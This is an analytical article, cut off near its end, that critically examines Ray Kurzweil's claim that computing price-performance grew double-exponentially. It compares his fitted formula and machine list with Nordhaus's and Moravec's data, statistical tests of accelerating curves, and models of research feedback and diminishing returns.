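# Kurzweil's claim of "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" in computing

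## What Kurzweil claimed and what double-exponential growth means

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who writes about long-run trends in technology, including the price-performance of computing. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, usually $1,000 in constant (inflation-adjusted) dollars. People commonly describe its enormous rise over the twentieth century as exponential growth, meaning that it doubled at roughly regular intervals. Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that the doublings have been coming faster, a pattern he describes as "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth".

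The best-known statement of the claim is in Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples, but Kurzweil's points curved upward. He wrote that speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. He gave no separate figure for the years between 1966 and 2001.

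Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls this pattern "double" exponential growth. The book's mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), repeats the three doubling times with looser dates: three years early in the century, two in the middle, and one at the time of writing. In the main text, Kurzweil calls the effect "gentle but unmistakable", and the curvature is small compared with the overall rise.

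### How the claim took shape

In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a June 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) initially described every calculator and computer since 1890 as forming an essentially straight line on a logarithmic chart, with a doubling every 18 months. By the time of his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can bend several times, to 49 machines. He reported that the result was close to a straight line, with a slight upward bend. He wrote that the bend might come from two exponential trends interacting, but he allowed for the more cautious reading that there is only one level of exponential growth.

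Kurzweil soon dropped this caution. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), printed in the journal Partisan Review, he said that he had expected a straight line but found another exponential, with doubling times of three years, two years and one year. The essay's chart, published a year later, still had 49 machines, so the firmer wording does not seem to reflect more data.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published a similar chart of 150 machines in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998). He reported a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster growth afterwards. These gains imply a doubling about every four years and then about every two. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of the same book, puts the doubling time at two years from the 1950s through the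 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. By this account the one-year doubling was quite recent, whereas a reader of Kurzweil's essay could easily date it from 1966. Moravec also claimed less about the shape of the curve, since double-exponential growth is only one of many kinds of faster-than-exponential growth.

### Exponential, superexponential and double-exponential growth

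A quantity's doubling time is the time it would take to double at its current growth rate. The doubling time is constant in exponential growth and shrinks in superexponential growth. Double-exponential growth is superexponential growth in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time falls by the same percentage each year.

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and double once in their first decade. The first keeps doubling once a decade. The second doubles one more time each decade than in the decade before (one, two, three, four, then five doublings). The third doubles twice as many times each decade as in the decade before (one, two, four, eight, then sixteen).

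| Years elapsed | Exponential | Superexponential, one extra doubling each decade | Double-exponential, twice the doublings each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 40 | 16 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 50 | 32 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |

The two accelerating columns are identical for twenty years and still close after thirty. If Kurzweil's doubling times of three, two and one years are right, growth was superexponential. But three rounded figures fit several accelerating curves about equally well, so they cannot show that the growth was double-exponential.

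### The formula Kurzweil fitted

The essay does contain something more exact than the three doubling times. Kurzweil gave a formula that, he wrote, matches the twentieth-century data, and the appendix of 2005 has it unchanged:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the inner power equals 1, so the whole exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. A thousand dollars then bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, in a century.

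The doubling time in any year follows from the slope of the exponent. In 1900 the slope is 6.00 × ln(3.4)/100, or about 0.073 powers of ten per year. A doubling is 0.301 powers of ten, so it takes 0.301/0.073, or about 4.1 years. The doubling time then shrinks by a factor of 3.4 per century, halving roughly every 57 years.

| Year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 18% | 4.1 years |
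| 1950 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 78% | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 120% | 0.88 years |

The formula closely matches the doubling times that Kurzweil stated in words for the earlier periods. It yields an average doubling time of about 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950, against his three, and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, against his two. The match is weaker for the latest period. The average from 1966 to 2000 is about 1.5 years, and the doubling time does not reach one year until 2015. Kurzweil's own figure for this period also varies. Beside the formula he wrote that the doubling time was close to one year during the 1990s, while in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he put it at less than one year. His "every year" is best read as a rounded figure, which makes the acceleration look somewhat stronger than it is in the fitted curve.

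The formula's curve bends only gently on the logarithmic chart. A straight line between its values for 1900 and 2000 would mean a constant doubling time of 2.1 years. For 1950, that line gives about 160 calculations per second per $1,000, while the formula gives about 1.2. The gap is more than a hundredfold, but that is only about two powers of ten on a chart that covers more than fourteen. Kurzweil could therefore report a nearly straight line in 1999 and an exponential curve soon afterwards without contradicting himself.

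### Why the claim is different from Moore's law

Kurzweil claimed more than ordinary exponential growth, though people often read him as describing just that, usually under the name of Moore's law. A review in The New York Review of Books called his 1999 book an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His law is about the number of components, not calculations per dollar, and it applies only to integrated circuits, which date from around 1958. Its doubling time is also meant to be constant. When Moore revised his estimate, he lengthened it, from twelve months in the mid-1960s to twenty-four in the mid-1970s.

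Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one episode in a longer history. He calls each way of building computers a "paradigm" and counts four before the integrated circuit: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he again described Moore's law as just one of the paradigms. He added that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days at MIT in the 1960s and would do so again in 25 years. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings. That means one doubling every 16 or 17 months over the first four decades or so, and one every ten months over the next 25 years, so he was repeating the claim of acceleration without using the term.

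Price-performance could double every year, even though transistor counts took two years to double, because transistors became both cheaper and faster. By Kurzweil's figures, the price of an average transistor halved about every 1.6 years, and transistors became about a thousand times faster in thirty years, which is a doubling every three years. Adding the two rates, 1/1.6 plus 1/3, gives about 0.96 doublings per year. Kurzweil estimates that the cost per transistor cycle, which combines price and speed, halved every 1.1 years, before any gains from better processor design. These figures don't require the rate of growth to increase, since price-performance that kept doubling every year would be growing exponentially at a constant rate.

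Some writers who noticed that the doubling time was shrinking also treated the two ideas as one. Bostrom reported in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the doubling time of processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months, and that the latest data suggested twelve months. He discussed all of this as Moore's law.

One of Kurzweil's favourite illustrations adds to the confusion, because ordinary exponential growth would produce it too. He wrote in 2001 that computing had taken ninety years to reach the first MIPS (million instructions per second) per $1,000 and was now adding another every day. By 2005 his figure was one every five hours. He derived it from a level of 2,000 MIPS per $1,000 and a doubling time of about 400 days, which together mean a gain of five MIPS a day. This calculation uses only the current doubling time and would give the same result if the doubling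 time had never changed, so the illustration is not evidence that growth was faster than exponential.

### Why the growth stays finite

Kurzweil is best known for predicting a "Singularity", a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid that it transforms human life. In mathematics a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, but Kurzweil wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates will remain finite, though extraordinarily large. In 2001 he also attributed the apparent break in history to the limited human point of view.

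His formula supports his claim, since 3.4 raised to any finite power is a finite number. A quantity would reach infinity if, for example, its first doubling took ten years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before. The doubling times would add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that period. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time halves once every 57 years, however many doublings happen in between, so it never falls to zero.

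The appendix also considers runaway equations, in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil set them aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he judged that the trends so far matched a double exponential. Finite resources are a good reason to reject a literal infinity, but they don't favor double-exponential growth over the many slower curves that also avoid infinity.

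### The "20,000 years of progress"

Kurzweil's claim about computing is often linked to his prediction that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He presents the two ideas together, notably in *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), which lists both among its principles. But the 20,000-year figure concerns a different quantity, the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he says this rate doubles every decade.

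His evidence for that decade is the speed at which inventions spread, not the price of computers. In the notes to his 2005 book, Kurzweil measured how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web seven. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4 percent a year, which would halve it in about nine years. Eleven such halvings in a century would bring the rate of progress to about 2,000 times its level in 2000. That is the rate at the end of the century, while the 20,000 years are the total progress accumulated over the century.

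Simple arithmetic reproduces the total. If the rate doubles every decade, it reaches 2 times the starting rate at the end of the first decade, 4 times at the end of the second, and 1,024 times at the end of the tenth. Counting each decade as ten years at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Kurzweil seems to have counted this way. The same method gives two other figures he uses, exactly 100 years of progress for the first 25 calendar years and, in his 2004 and 2005 texts, about 20 years for the whole twentieth century.

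Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates the total, because the rate is lower for most of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is 10/ln(2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's number is therefore around 40 percent too high on his own assumption, although it has the right order of magnitude.

The assumption that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade is much steeper than the computing formula, in which the growth rate takes 57 years to double. Even if a record of computer prices fully confirmed the formula, it would not test that assumption.

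## The record of machines from 1900 to 2000

Kurzweil's evidence for the twentieth century is the set of 49 machines on his chart. The list in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* covers five paradigms, from Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Kurzweil dated to 1900, to a Pentium II personal computer from 1998.

| Paradigm | Number of machines | Dates | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 5 | 1900–1928 | Hollerith Tabulator, Monroe Calculator |
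| Relays | 3 | 1939–1941 | Zuse 2, Bell Calculator Model 1 |
| Vacuum tubes | 11 | 1943–1955 | Colossus, ENIAC |
| Discrete transistors | 12 | 1958–1966 | IBM 7090, CDC 6600 |
| Integrated circuits | 18 | 1968–1998 | Cray I, Apple II |

The list includes only five machines from before 1939, compared with 23 from 1943 to 1966. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, but only three machines, from 1911, 1919 and 1928, cover almost three decades of that period.

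Kurzweil called the machines "notable" in the book and "famous" in the 2001 essay, but neither word gives a rule for choosing them. A computer may become famous for being the first of its kind or for selling well, not only for being good value. The list also includes the Cray I, a supercomputer, and the Apple II, a home computer, under 1977. It is therefore not strictly a series of the best value available at each date.

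A strict best-of-its-day series would include a machine only if it beat every earlier one. This helps when records are patchy, because researchers don't need to find every mediocre computer. The series can show how fast the best machines improved, but not what a typical buyer got for the money, and it can never fall, even if prices rise for a while. If researchers overlook a record-setting machine from 1925, progress will seem to stall in the 1920s and then leap when the next record appears. Such gaps affect the curvature of the trend more than its overall rise.

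### Tuomi's objections to the data

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who studies technological change, challenged the dataset in 2003, and Kurzweil quoted his objections in a published reply the same year. One objection was that the Analytical Engine does not belong around 1900, since Babbage designed it in the nineteenth century and never completed it. Tuomi also disputed Kurzweil's price of $3 million for the IBM 7090, a transistor computer from 1959. The historian Paul Ceruzzi put the price at $1.6 million to $2 million.

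Kurzweil replied that removing both machines barely changes the trend. This is surely right for the IBM 7090, because the lower prices would make it 1.5 to 1.9 times better value, less than one doubling on a chart that covers more than forty. The Analytical Engine matters more, because it is the earliest point and one of only five from the first 38 years. The chart would still show an enormous rise without it, but the claim of acceleration depends on comparing early growth with later growth, and there is very little other data on early growth.

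Tuomi's broader objection was that there is no single valid measure of computing power. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, had made a related argument about Moore's law, which people had stretched from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. The difficulty is easy to see in the formula that Moravec used to compare machines:

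computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator estimates how much information the machine handles in one step. The denominator is the average time per step, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. That ratio is a reasonable guess for only some uses, and the formula leaves out most of what modern computers do.

Kurzweil also changed the unit for the projected part of his chart. His values from 2000 onward assume simple neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. This change does not affect the 49 machines, but a hundredfold change is about as large as the gap in 1950 between his fitted curve and a straight line, so a careless change of unit could create or hide much of the curvature.

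### Nordhaus's series

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built the main alternative to Kurzweil's series. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared 253 devices with calculation by hand. A person has one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. For early calculators, Nordhaus relied mainly on addition time. For computers from the 1940s to about 1975, he used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time spent on input and output. After that he used benchmarks, which measure how quickly a computer completes a standard set of programs.

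Nordhaus then estimated the cost of a calculation. He spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. Kurzweil's measure includes only the purchase price. Nordhaus's series isn't completely independent of the earlier work, because he drew on Moravec's formula and some of Moravec's estimates.

By this measure, the real cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the fall coming after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated a separate trend for each decade from 1945, and the table shows his rates as doubling times. The last column gives the average doubling time for the same years under Kurzweil's fitted formula.

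| Period | Annual fall in cost (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
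| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two series show similar average growth since 1945, with price-performance doubling roughly every year and a half, but they differ greatly for the decades before. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies that price-performance rose about 10,000-fold from 1910 to 1950, while Nordhaus's trends imply a rise of about twelvefold. Nordhaus's estimate of growth before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another calculation in Nordhaus's paper, based on the typical machine of each period, gives gains of around 3 percent a year, about the same as in the rest of the economy.

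Nordhaus warned that the early data are weak. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. But a threefold error can't explain an almost thousandfold disagreement.

A rough check suggests that Kurzweil's formula greatly understates the computing power per dollar of early machines. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one. The faster clerk's speed equals about one modern computer instruction every 25 seconds by Nordhaus's conversion. The formula gives one calculation every five and a half hours per $1,000 in 1909, so an adding machine would have needed to cost about $800,000 in constant dollars to fit the formula. Manufacturers made roughly 120,000 calculating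 machines between 1901 and 1910, and offices would hardly have bought them at close to that price. The conversion is crude, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion. If the formula's early values are too low, it exaggerates growth in the first half of the century.

Nordhaus's main finding was a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. A statistical search gave 1944 as the most likely date, although the data did not clearly distinguish it from nearby years. The date makes sense historically, because the 1940s brought relays, vacuum tubes and the stored program, which together turned the calculator into the computer. By Nordhaus's account, the best mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had been perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

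Earlier versions of the data gave a similar result. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) covered only 107 devices but also found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war, followed by growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. A later draft put the postwar rate at close to 50 percent a year. The 2007 paper gives 45 percent a year since 1945, but this is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary annual growth of 57 percent, so the estimates may be closer than they look.

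Nordhaus also examined how much the choice of measure matters, which bears on Tuomi's broader objection. A colleague timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the 410 billion given by the index, which was built by linking many different measures together.

Short-run growth rates were less consistent. Performance across the same 30 computers, tested between December 1998 and November 1999, improved by 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on another. From 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus's index grew by 62 percent a year and a benchmark for personal computers by 52 percent. These last two rates mean doubling times of 1.1 and 1.3 years. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time takes about 14 years to shrink from 1.3 to 1.1 years. Tuomi's objection therefore barely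 weakens the claim that price-performance grew enormously, but it is a serious problem for measuring a gentle acceleration.

### How a single break can look like continuous acceleration

Suppose that price-performance doubled every ten years until 1945 and every 18 months after that. The average doubling time since 1900 would then be 6.4 years in 1950, 3.1 years in 1975 and 2.4 years in 2000. The average keeps falling because the fast period makes up a growing share of the record, even though the actual doubling time has not changed since 1945.

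Fitting a smooth curve produces the same illusion. On a logarithmic chart, this history is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A double-exponential curve can't have a corner, so the best fit spreads the bend over the whole century and shows growth speeding up in every decade, including those when it was steady.

Data from the postwar years alone can distinguish the two histories. A single break in the 1940s can explain why growth was faster after 1950 than before, but not why Kurzweil's doubling time fell from two years in the 1950s to one year by 2001. Nordhaus's figures also show faster growth late in the century. The cost of a calculation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after 1980, for doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years.

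But this later acceleration was not continuous. In Nordhaus's series, growth slowed for three decades after 1955, which he could not explain, and then the doubling time fell abruptly from 3.2 years to 0.9. The speed-up from 1985 is statistically significant, so his results show more than a single wartime break followed by steady growth. A double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink throughout, but it lengthened for most of the postwar period.

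Others see steady exponential growth in the record, with no break or acceleration. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), the investor Steve Jurvetson argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but that computation as a whole tends toward a "pure exponential" as one technology replaces another. He sees no meaningful effect from the Great Depression or the world wars. The long record can look straight on a logarithmic chart, but deciding whether it is straight requires a statistical test.

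### The test on six technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran such a test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. Koh and Magee assembled six long series: the density of information storage, the speed of data transmission, the speed of computation, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Only one, instructions per second per dollar, measures the price-performance of computing.

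Koh and Magee thought all six trends were roughly exponential. To check this, Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting points in each series and fitted a flexible family of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and speed of growth, and λ sets the curve's shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if it is negative. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a constant amount each year, which is about 0.7 years per decade for a λ of −0.1.

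The model also allows for errors that persist, so that if one record is well above the trend, the next is likely to be above it too. Without this allowance, a run of high points could look like several independent pieces of evidence that the trend is bending. λ was still negative by a statistically significant amount in all six series, which means that growth was superexponential over the full record.

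Nagy and colleagues then compared four accelerating curves, including the double exponential that Kurzweil had proposed, to see which fit best. The parameter counts below include two for the errors, one for their size and one for how long they persist.

| Curve | Doubling time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 4 |
| Hyperbola (the curve above with negative λ) | Falls by the same number of years each year | 5 |
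| Double exponential | Falls by the same percentage each year | 5 |
| Two-piece exponential | Constant except for one sudden change | 6 |

A curve with more parameters can bend more freely, so it will usually fit past data better even if it describes nothing real. The comparison therefore used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a score for fit with a penalty for complexity:

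BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if the curve were correct. A lower BIC is better, and for a series of 40 points, each extra parameter adds ln(40), or about 3.7, to the BIC. An extra parameter is therefore worth including only if it makes the observed data more than six times as probable.

The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six and came third overall. However, the differences in score were too small to rank the accelerating curves with any confidence. Nagy and colleagues called it "a very close race" and could not rule out that the double exponential would make the best predictions.

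This outcome favors Kurzweil less than the rejection of the plain exponential might suggest. The two-piece exponential had the best scores, and it contains a single break of the kind Nordhaus described, whereas the hyperbola and the double exponential imply continuous acceleration. A separate test rejected the plain exponential in favor of the two-piece version in all six series. The data are therefore compatible with steady growth at one rate and then another. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this interpretation. They did not consider their breakpoints to be technological revolutions, and they pointed out that a trend that can change once without explanation might well change again.

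The hyperbola has the opposite problem, since it reaches infinite performance at a finite date and the pattern would have to break down before then. Kurzweil set aside curves of this kind. The estimates of that date were also too uncertain to be useful.

The paper's appendix gives a possible explanation for the hyperbola that does not involve technology improving itself. If an innovation needs many components and arrives only when the last one is ready, statistical theory limits the pattern of arrival times to three basic forms. If the costs of independent technologies also add up, these forms lead to superexponential, exponential and slower growth. The negative λ in the data corresponds to superexponential growth. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to show that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the cause.

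Nagy and colleagues also cautioned that a curve's fit to past data is an unreliable guide to its predictions. The four curves lie close together over the historical period but diverge widely afterwards, so later prices can do more to distinguish them than further work on the twentieth century.

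## The feedback model offered as an explanation

Kurzweil attributes the rise in computing's price-performance to the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil added a second feedback loop, in which people devote more resources to improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. He argued that this loop makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

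### The model step by step

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix of 2005, puts the argument into equations. V is price-performance, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c1 to c4 are constants. The basic model has two assumptions:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

The first means that twice the knowledge gives twice the price-performance. The second means that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to price-performance. Together they give dW/dt = c1c2W, so knowledge grows by the same percentage every year:

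W = W0e^(c1c2t)

Price-performance is proportional to knowledge, so it grows exponentially too, with a constant doubling time of ln(2)/(c1c2). In this model, therefore, computers that help build better computers produce only ordinary exponential growth.

The acceleration comes from spending on computing, N, which Kurzweil assumed grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to both spending and price-performance:

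N = c3e^(c4t)

dW/dt = c2NV = c1c2c3e^(c4t)W

Dividing the last equation by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c1c2c3e^(c4t). This rate rises exponentially, so the growth is double-exponential. The full solution is:

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)]

Kurzweil's version omits the −1, which changes only the meaning of the constant W0. His conclusion does follow from his assumptions.

He had made a more serious slip in 2001, when he started from the same assumptions but gave this solution:

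V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents. The formula is therefore Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. This is faster than exponential growth but slower than double exponential growth. For example, a quantity might double once in one decade, twice in the next and three times in the one after. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines was a true double exponential, so his 2001 model does not produce the curve he printed beside it. The 2005 solution is a double exponential.

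In the appendix, Kurzweil also derived a double exponential from a network effect. He reasoned that each user of a network with n users gains a benefit proportional to log(n), so the network's value is proportional to n × log(n). Applying this to knowledge, he wrote dW/dt = W + W ln(W), whose solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C is a constant. But he gave no evidence that pieces of knowledge benefit one another as network users do. He chose the W ln(W) term because the trends already seemed to match a double exponential, so the derivation does not independently support one.

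Small changes to these equations give very different results. If dW/dt = W^a, W grows exponentially when a is exactly 1 but reaches infinity at a finite date when a is even slightly higher. Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity this way, yet his own description of technology leads to them. He described spending as rising because computers improve, but his equations make it rise at a fixed rate whatever computers do. If spending were proportional to price-performance, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity. He also called it conservative to make V proportional to W, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If V instead rose exponentially with W, W would reach infinity in the basic feedback loop even without extra spending.

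### How fast spending grew

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending, so it should double whenever spending doubles. For the model to match his fitted formula, in which the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, spending must have grown by only about 1.2 percent a year.

Tuomi objected in 2003 that the semiconductor industry's growth over GDP was falling, which would weaken the second feedback loop. Kurzweil answered that growth of 18 percent a year is still exponential. This satisfies the equations, which require a steady growth rate but not a high one. Spending that grows at that rate, though, doubles every 4.2 years and rises about 140-fold in thirty years. According to the model, the growth rate of price-performance should have risen 140-fold as well, whereas in the fitted formula it rises by a factor of 1.4. Industry revenue is an imperfect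 measure of the resources that go into improving computers, but this can hardly account for a hundredfold gap.

Tuomi's objection is stronger as a point about the future. If an industry starts at 2 percent of an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, and the industry keeps growing by 18 percent a year, it will be as large as the whole economy in 29 years. Its growth rate must fall towards the economy's well before then.

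### Diminishing returns

The model produces too much acceleration because it assumes that doubling the effort always doubles the rate of discovery. If the easiest improvements come first, each doubling of effort will bring less than a doubling of progress. The appendix does not cover this case, but the calculation is short. Suppose that

dW/dt = k(NV)^b

where k is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. When b is 0.5, for example, four times the effort brings only twice the progress. If V is still proportional to W and spending grows at a rate g, the solution is

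W^(1−b) = Ae^(bgt) + B

where A and B are constants. The exponential term eventually dominates, so knowledge and price-performance both settle into ordinary exponential growth at a rate of bg/(1 − b). Growth can speed up for a while on the way to that rate, but then the acceleration stops.

| Value of b | Long-run growth rate | Doubling time if spending grows 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | g/3 | 12.6 years |
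| 0.5 | g | 4.2 years |
| 0.8 | 4g | 1.0 years |
| 0.9 | 9g | 0.5 years |
| 1 (Kurzweil's assumption) | No limit | Keeps shrinking |

With b at 0.8, price-performance doubles about every year, as Kurzweil reported for 2001, but the doubling time stays the same. Tuomi's objection also matters more in this version, because the growth rate of price-performance depends directly on g. If spending grows more slowly, progress slows down too, whereas under Kurzweil's assumption it would still accelerate, but by less.

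This result depends on spending growing independently of price-performance. If spending rose in proportion to price-performance, as the second feedback loop suggests, growth would accelerate whenever b was above 0.5. The acceleration could last only until computing took up a large share of the economy.

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, they estimated the number of researchers from the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms between 1971 and 2014. Density kept doubling about every two years, so progress per researcher must have fallen. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running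 out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues concluded that exponential growth continues because rising effort offsets falling research productivity.

With chip density as V and the number of researchers as N, the modified model gives b a value of about 0.84. This rough estimate is close enough to 1 for rapid growth but still too low for lasting acceleration.

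Price-performance improved faster than chip density, but even by Kurzweil's formula, its growth rate rose only 1.7-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Under Kurzweil's model, both should have risen by the same factor.

The newest reply to Bloom and colleagues, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), covers the economy as a whole. It found that US firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising, but that firms' growth has fallen after accounting for patenting. Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled since 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's explanation is that firms still produce good ideas but have more trouble turning them into sales and market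 share.

This explanation fits chips poorly. Chip density is a property of products that manufacturers make, and it kept rising on schedule, so there was no failure to bring ideas to market. Patents are also a doubtful measure of progress. Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that patent counts measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. If so, a steady number of patents per researcher would be unsurprising even if each patent contributed less. The breakthrough measure partly answers this criticism, but it doesn't show that improving chips takes no more effort than before.

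A better defence of Kurzweil is that people also get better at finding ideas. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* accepts the evidence of Bloom and colleagues but argues that better methods and greater effort have usually outpaced the rising difficulty. On this view, acceleration is the long-run pattern and the slower growth of the past fifty years is an exception.

A similar disagreement followed Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, in which the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that almost every measure of human output has grown that way over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. Christiano said that the simplest economic models of growth with feedback would produce this pattern. But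 he noted that GDP has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, a period that covers most of the history of electronic computers. Feedback can evidently make growth accelerate over thousands of years without doing so in every period or industry.

### The succession of paradigms

Kurzweil also argues, without equations, that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method reaches its limits. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and transistors took over. A new paradigm starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens, so overall growth can continue. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

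This explains well how growth can outlast any one technology, but it does not explain why growth would accelerate. If every paradigm brings a thousandfold improvement and lasts twenty years, price-performance will double every two years indefinitely. For growth to speed up, later paradigms must bring larger improvements or arrive at shorter intervals.

The intervals did not shrink in computing. On Kurzweil's list, the relay, vacuum-tube and discrete-transistor machines together cover 27 years, from 1939 to 1966. The integrated-circuit machines cover the next thirty, and the paradigm has continued since, because graphics processors and AI chips are also integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time fell from two years to one during this single paradigm, so a change of paradigm cannot have caused the drop.

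Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, raised a different objection. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

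X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

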